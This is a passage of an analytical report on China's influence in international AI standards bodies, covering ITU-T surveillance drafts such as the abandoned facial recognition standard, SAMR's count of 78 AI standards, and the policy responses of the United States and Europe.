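China's role was strongest in multimedia. The Question on AI-enabled multimedia applications in Study Group 16 had five AI work items in 2017–2020, more than any other Question. China had proposed all of them, and both rapporteurs were Chinese. A Chinese editor was also solely responsible for ITU-T's AI standardization roadmap, which reviews existing standards and identifies gaps. A roadmap can influence which projects people propose next, though it imposes no technical requirements.

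China was less prominent in ITU-T's focus groups, which are temporary groups that explore a subject before a study group takes it up. Exovera found significant Chinese involvement in only a few of those on AI, including one on digital agriculture with three Chinese vice-chairs and one on environmental efficiency with a chair from Huawei.

ITU-T has since merged Study Group 16 into a new Study Group 21, which now produces standards on foundation models and AI agents. One of these is F.748.46, whose listed supporting members are all Chinese. Most of the AI items in 2022–2024 with at least one Chinese editor also had no editors or supporters from outside China. The lack of foreign supporters does not show that foreign members opposed the texts or had no effect on them, since they could comment without becoming supporters.

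### What the figure of 78 may include

In November 2026, SAMR announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 were general standards, in areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 were for particular industries, and 15 Chinese technical bodies had worked on them.

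The figure of 78 standards appears to cover only ISO and IEC. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), the Chinese version of the story, links the work to those two organizations and does not mention the ITU. If the figure does exclude the ITU, China's AI standards at ITU-T would be in addition to the 78.

Even the 29 general standards far outnumber the 11 that SESEC listed for SC 42 eleven months earlier. New projects may explain part of the difference, but work in other committees probably explains more. For example, Exovera found Chinese experts leading an ISO/IEC project on labelling emotions for computer interfaces and helping to draft another on spoken interaction. Both concern human-computer interaction, one of the areas SAMR named, and neither was on SESEC's list for SC 42.

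The 49 industry standards could come from a wide range of committees. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* describes Chinese experts leading JTC 1's groups on smart cities, brain-computer interfaces and the coordination of work on drones. Standards from groups like these may involve AI without being mainly about it, and SAMR has not explained how it decides which standards to count.

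The total also mixes projects at different stages. One of SAMR's examples, an AI standard for running smart cities, had only just been approved as a project, with experts from 16 countries taking part. Another, the first part of a series on using AI to predict when industrial equipment will need maintenance, has already been published. The total may also count each part of a series as a separate standard, or include revisions of older documents.

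All this makes 78 hard to compare with the other counts. SAMR also gave no total for all countries, so China's share cannot be calculated.

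## Are Western worries about China's influence justified?

The large number of Chinese proposals worries Western governments for three main reasons. The standards might favour Chinese products and patents, they might make surveillance seem normal, and the Chinese government might distort the process by directing its companies and swamping committees with drafts. Some evidence supports each worry, most of it from ITU-T. There is much less evidence that Chinese-led AI standards have changed what other countries buy or how they regulate.

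### Products and patents

A company gains if a standard describes what it already sells, because its competitors then have to redesign their products. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* relays one example from the Financial Times. An anonymous source who worked closely with the ITU told the newspaper that a proposed standard for smart street lights closely matched ZTE's Smart Street 2.0. This is a single account about one product, and companies everywhere propose standards based on what they know how to build.

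Patents can add royalties to that advantage. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, accepts this but is otherwise sceptical of the alarm over China. The usual example is 5G, where Chinese companies coordinated their efforts. CSET considers 5G an exception because Huawei and ZTE had a technical lead that gave them leverage.

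Sheehan and Feldgoise also describe a way for China to protect its market. If ITU-T approves a Chinese domestic standard, China can require foreign companies to follow it in China and say that this complies with WTO rules, which favour international standards. Those companies would be at a disadvantage even if no other country used the standard.

Another fear is that loans with conditions about standards will tie poorer countries to Chinese technology. Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for documented cases and found only a handful, all involving railways, though they add that other cases may not have been publicized. A railway built to a Chinese specification may need Chinese parts for decades. AI software is probably easier to replace, although a city might struggle to replace a whole camera network.

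### The facial recognition draft

The best-known case of Chinese influence on AI standards became public through leaked documents. In December 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Earlier that year, the United States had put Dahua, a security camera maker, on a trade blacklist for its role in abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China.

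The draft on facial recognition required systems to keep a database of people's facial features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The draft suggested that police could use the technology to examine people in public places and employers could use it to check attendance. Police could also find fugitives by comparing a national database of wanted people with one of the local population.

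Technical standards do not usually go as far as requiring systems to store people's race. Axios, in *China's move on face-recognition standards*, compared such standards to the MP3 format, which specifies how to encode a file so that any device can play it, but not what people may record. If a city wrote a standard with the race requirement into a tender, every bidder would have to supply a system that recorded race. Human rights lawyers therefore objected that the draft had moved from technical specification into policy.

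Mehwish Ansari of the human rights organization Article 19 said ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present", and thought it was too early to set standards in this field. Richard Wingfield of the human rights company Global Partners Digital worried about Africa, where governments tended to follow China and the ITU because they lacked the resources to write their own standards. Others feared that China would claim UN approval for its own use of the technology.

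The draft never became a standard. It probably began with ITU's *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems*, a contribution from October 2017. ITU's work programme entry, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), shows that the study group registered the draft that November under the code F.FRAVSReqs. The editor submitted a new version in October 2019. ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance* (2019) lists that version as open only to members, so outsiders had to rely on the leak to learn what it contained.

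The Financial Times had expected the group to finish the draft by the end of 2019 and approve it through the fast route. Instead, in March 2020, the group moved it to the slower process, in which ITU-T consults member states. The group put no text forward under that process at its next meeting, in June, according to ITU (2020). In April 2021, 19 European countries and the EU jointly proposed ending the work, and the UK separately proposed deleting it, according to a list of meeting documents from ITU (2021). The group agreed that month to stop. There is no reason in the public record, but the group probably stopped because of publicity and government opposition.

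Other work on video surveillance went ahead at the same meeting, as the summary from ITU (2021) shows. Chinese organizations had proposed the text or the project in each of these cases:

| Subject | Proposed by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software-defined cameras (F.735.2) | China Telecom, Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sent for final comments |
| Edge computing in video surveillance (F.743.12) | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Sent for final comments |
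| Tests for video surveillance networks (T.627) | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Sent for final comments |
| Intelligent surveillance cameras | China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei | New work item |
| Security of video surveillance | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Telecom | New work item |

The project on intelligent cameras seems to have become ITU's F.743.19, *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems*, which has almost the same title. A draft on recognizing vehicles also survived, and the study group was still carrying it forward in September 2024. ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) lists three editors, including both editors of the abandoned facial recognition draft.

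So the opponents stopped the most objectionable text, but not the wider work on surveillance. It is hard to tell from the titles how much that work matters, because a shop and a police force can use the same specification for connecting cameras. China is also not the only source of such standards. ISO/IEC's *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* (2024) covers mainly face recognition, including live matching against a watchlist, though it is also meant to help organizations use the technology responsibly.

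### Do governments adopt ITU standards?

Much of the alarm in 2019 rested on the claim that developing countries commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, but the evidence for this is thin. The Financial Times attributed the claim to experts and quoted Wingfield on Africa. Wouters later repeated it in an academic account, *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, but the footnotes lead back to the same newspaper report, other press coverage and Wingfield's remark. None of these accounts names an African or Asian government that wrote an ITU facial recognition standard into a law or tender. ITU-T never finished F.FRAVSReqs, so no government could have adopted it as an ITU standard.

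The evidence of Chinese equipment sales is stronger. A Carnegie study from September 2019 found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries, and Wouters notes that 36 of them had joined the Belt and Road Initiative. Uganda bought cameras with facial recognition from Huawei. But a government may buy a system because of its price, a loan or how it works, regardless of ITU standards. These sales suggest that Chinese surveillance technology can spread without the ITU's help.

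Even an approved standard may have little effect. In 2012, the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection (examining the contents of internet traffic), with an option for inspecting encrypted traffic. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, says in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that it is unclear who uses the standard. ITIF also argues that governments can refuse to use a harmful standard, but that would do little to protect people whose government wants the surveillance.

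Better data on who writes each standard and how widely people use it could settle the question. Exovera recommended that any additional funding for standards bodies depend on their publishing this data.

### Weak proposals and founding documents

Exovera reports that experts have complained about Chinese representatives submitting many poor proposals that solve no real problem and often aren't technical. Sheehan and Feldgoise blame subsidies for much of this. They say that committees often reject the proposals quickly, but that the volume still slows the committees' work and has driven some American companies out of bodies such as ITU-T. Those departures probably make the problem worse by leaving fewer people to object to weak proposals.

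However, Exovera also found that China often leads work on the basic documents for a new technology, such as vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures. One of these can matter more than dozens of narrow proposals, because later authors may reuse its terms and structure. If a reference architecture for smart cities includes a central video platform, people drafting later standards for cameras and storage may assume that every city has one.

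Both findings can be true, since some Chinese groups may write important documents while others seek subsidies. Exovera says only that China has "arguably" gained influence through the basic documents, and it did not measure how much later standards relied on them. In SC 42, China did not lead work on ISO/IEC 22989, the central document on AI terminology.

The number of proposals is a poor guide to influence. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) accuses American security officials of misusing participation data that NIST collected in 2019, by treating a rise in Chinese submissions as a rise in influence. The quality of early drafts probably matters more. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard, and that the Chinese government gives its companies the money and engineers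 to write them well.

### State direction and safeguards

The Chinese government has sometimes coordinated its participants openly. In September 2019, MIIT joined Huawei, China Mobile and China Unicom in proposing "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, to ITU-T. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two meetings on telecoms standards had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal.

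To find out how common such behaviour is, Sheehan and Feldgoise read comments that 15 private American organizations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. American standards professionals also told them privately that manipulation was the exception. The sample is small, and some organizations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington. Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative and want a wider survey.

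The rules also limit what a coordinated group can achieve. According to Exovera, most industry experts and other participants in standards work think ISO and IEC have strong enough safeguards to stop any one country from dominating, but they see ITU-T as an exception. Exovera still recommends watching the ISO and IEC groups that work on emerging technologies, since a small group could be easier to influence than the whole organization.

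ITIF blames ITU-T's weakness on the power of governments. Companies can join but cannot cast formal votes, and the public cannot read the drafts. But governments also ended work on F.FRAVSReqs, and the United States, the EU and others blocked New IP. American officials acted late on New IP, after industry representatives warned them. ITU-T can therefore stop a bad proposal, but only if enough governments notice it and object.

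The New IP case also shows the limits of Chinese coordination. ITIF says China wanted the Asian countries at the ITU to present the plan jointly, but they could not agree, so China persuaded Malaysia to take the lead. The plan failed despite Malaysia's help and a campaign for support in Africa.

Zhu and colleagues argue that Western accounts exaggerate the Chinese state's power. They point out that other countries have also used the state to develop technology, and that many now intervene more than they used to. Tim Rühlig, a researcher they cite, argues instead that the party-state effectively controls everything that matters for successful standards work, including private companies. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the government by the power it holds or by how often it uses that power. New IP shows that a ministry and companies can act together, but there is little evidence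 that they do so on most AI standards.

### The case that China makes

China presents its standards work as a service to other countries. In November 2026, SAMR said it was turning Chinese industrial practice and innovation into "global public goods", according to Xinhua. It also said that China had developed its guideline on generative AI risks jointly with several other countries. Sheehan and Feldgoise agree that widely accepted standards are effectively public goods, because they make trade and communication easier for everyone. Even so, the country whose companies wrote a standard may gain more from it than others do.

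China also argues, with some justification, that developing countries need a bigger voice. European and North American companies dominate many other standards bodies, according to the Financial Times, whereas companies from elsewhere tend to lead at the ITU. But a government's seat does not help its citizens much if they cannot see the drafts. Global Partners Digital's *Advocacy Bytes* (2024) warns that moving AI issues into intergovernmental bodies reduces transparency and accountability. And if African governments follow China because they have too few experts, as Wingfield said, they do not have much of a voice at the ITU either.

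Chinese media have also used the Western sceptics' arguments. In April 2023, Science and Technology Daily's *Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* repeated Sheehan and Feldgoise's criticism of Washington almost word for word, but its opening left out their remark that the Chinese Communist Party is not a trustworthy actor in standards bodies.

### Western responses

Some American measures made it harder to compete with China. After the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, American companies worried that sharing technical information with Huawei at a standards meeting might break the law, and some held back. The Commerce Department created an exemption for standards work in June 2020, but in August 2022 Exovera was still asking the government to clarify rules that could accidentally discourage American companies from taking part. The department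 widened the exemption the next month. Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that banning Chinese participation would do even more damage, and could destroy the international system.

In May 2023, the Biden administration published the first American strategy on standards for critical and emerging technologies. It treated standards as a security matter but still supported expert-led work. Analysts at China's CAICT made much the same complaint about the strategy that Americans had been making about China. Zhu and colleagues report that the analysts described it as a "high-intensity government intervention model" and pointed to its federal funding.

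The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more hostile to international bodies. The plan said that too many of their efforts on AI promoted burdensome rules or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. ITU-T had dropped its facial recognition draft four years earlier. The plan told officials to use America's position in standards bodies to promote its own approach and counter authoritarian influence, but did not call for withdrawal.

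The EU's standardization strategy of February 2022 aimed to strengthen Europe's role abroad and reduce foreign influence at home. A law passed later that year gave European countries' national standards bodies the final say over standards that the European Commission requests. The law limited the power of American as well as Chinese companies, but it did not change the rules at ISO, IEC or the ITU.

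Europe has also kept talking to China. In July 2026, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The visit included talks with CESI and the Chinese mirror committee about regulation, testing and possible cooperation, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). The two sides announced no joint standard.

The United States sought a more drastic change before the ITU's plenipotentiary conference in November 2026, where member states set the agency's work for the next four years. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the US proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the ITU's resolution on AI. It also wanted to bar the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Such a ban might have limited China's influence,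 but it could have stopped European efforts to put human rights into ITU texts. Those efforts had some success in 2024, though Global Partners Digital (2024) found that delegations still resisted direct references to human rights.

At the conference, governments agreed to work on AI standards for security and interoperability, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. It is unclear what happened to the American proposal, because the ITU has restricted access to the provisional final texts.

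The United States remains deeply involved in the ITU. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that the American candidate for secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won re-election with 164 of 173 votes. She succeeded China's Zhao Houlin, who led the agency from 2015 to 2022. Seizo Onoe of Japan heads the standardization sector, and China and the United States both won seats on the ITU's Council. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026), a former American official who worked on internet governance, sees Europe and the Trump administration cooperating at the ITU despite their wider disputes, and thinks the open battles there with Russia and China are fading.
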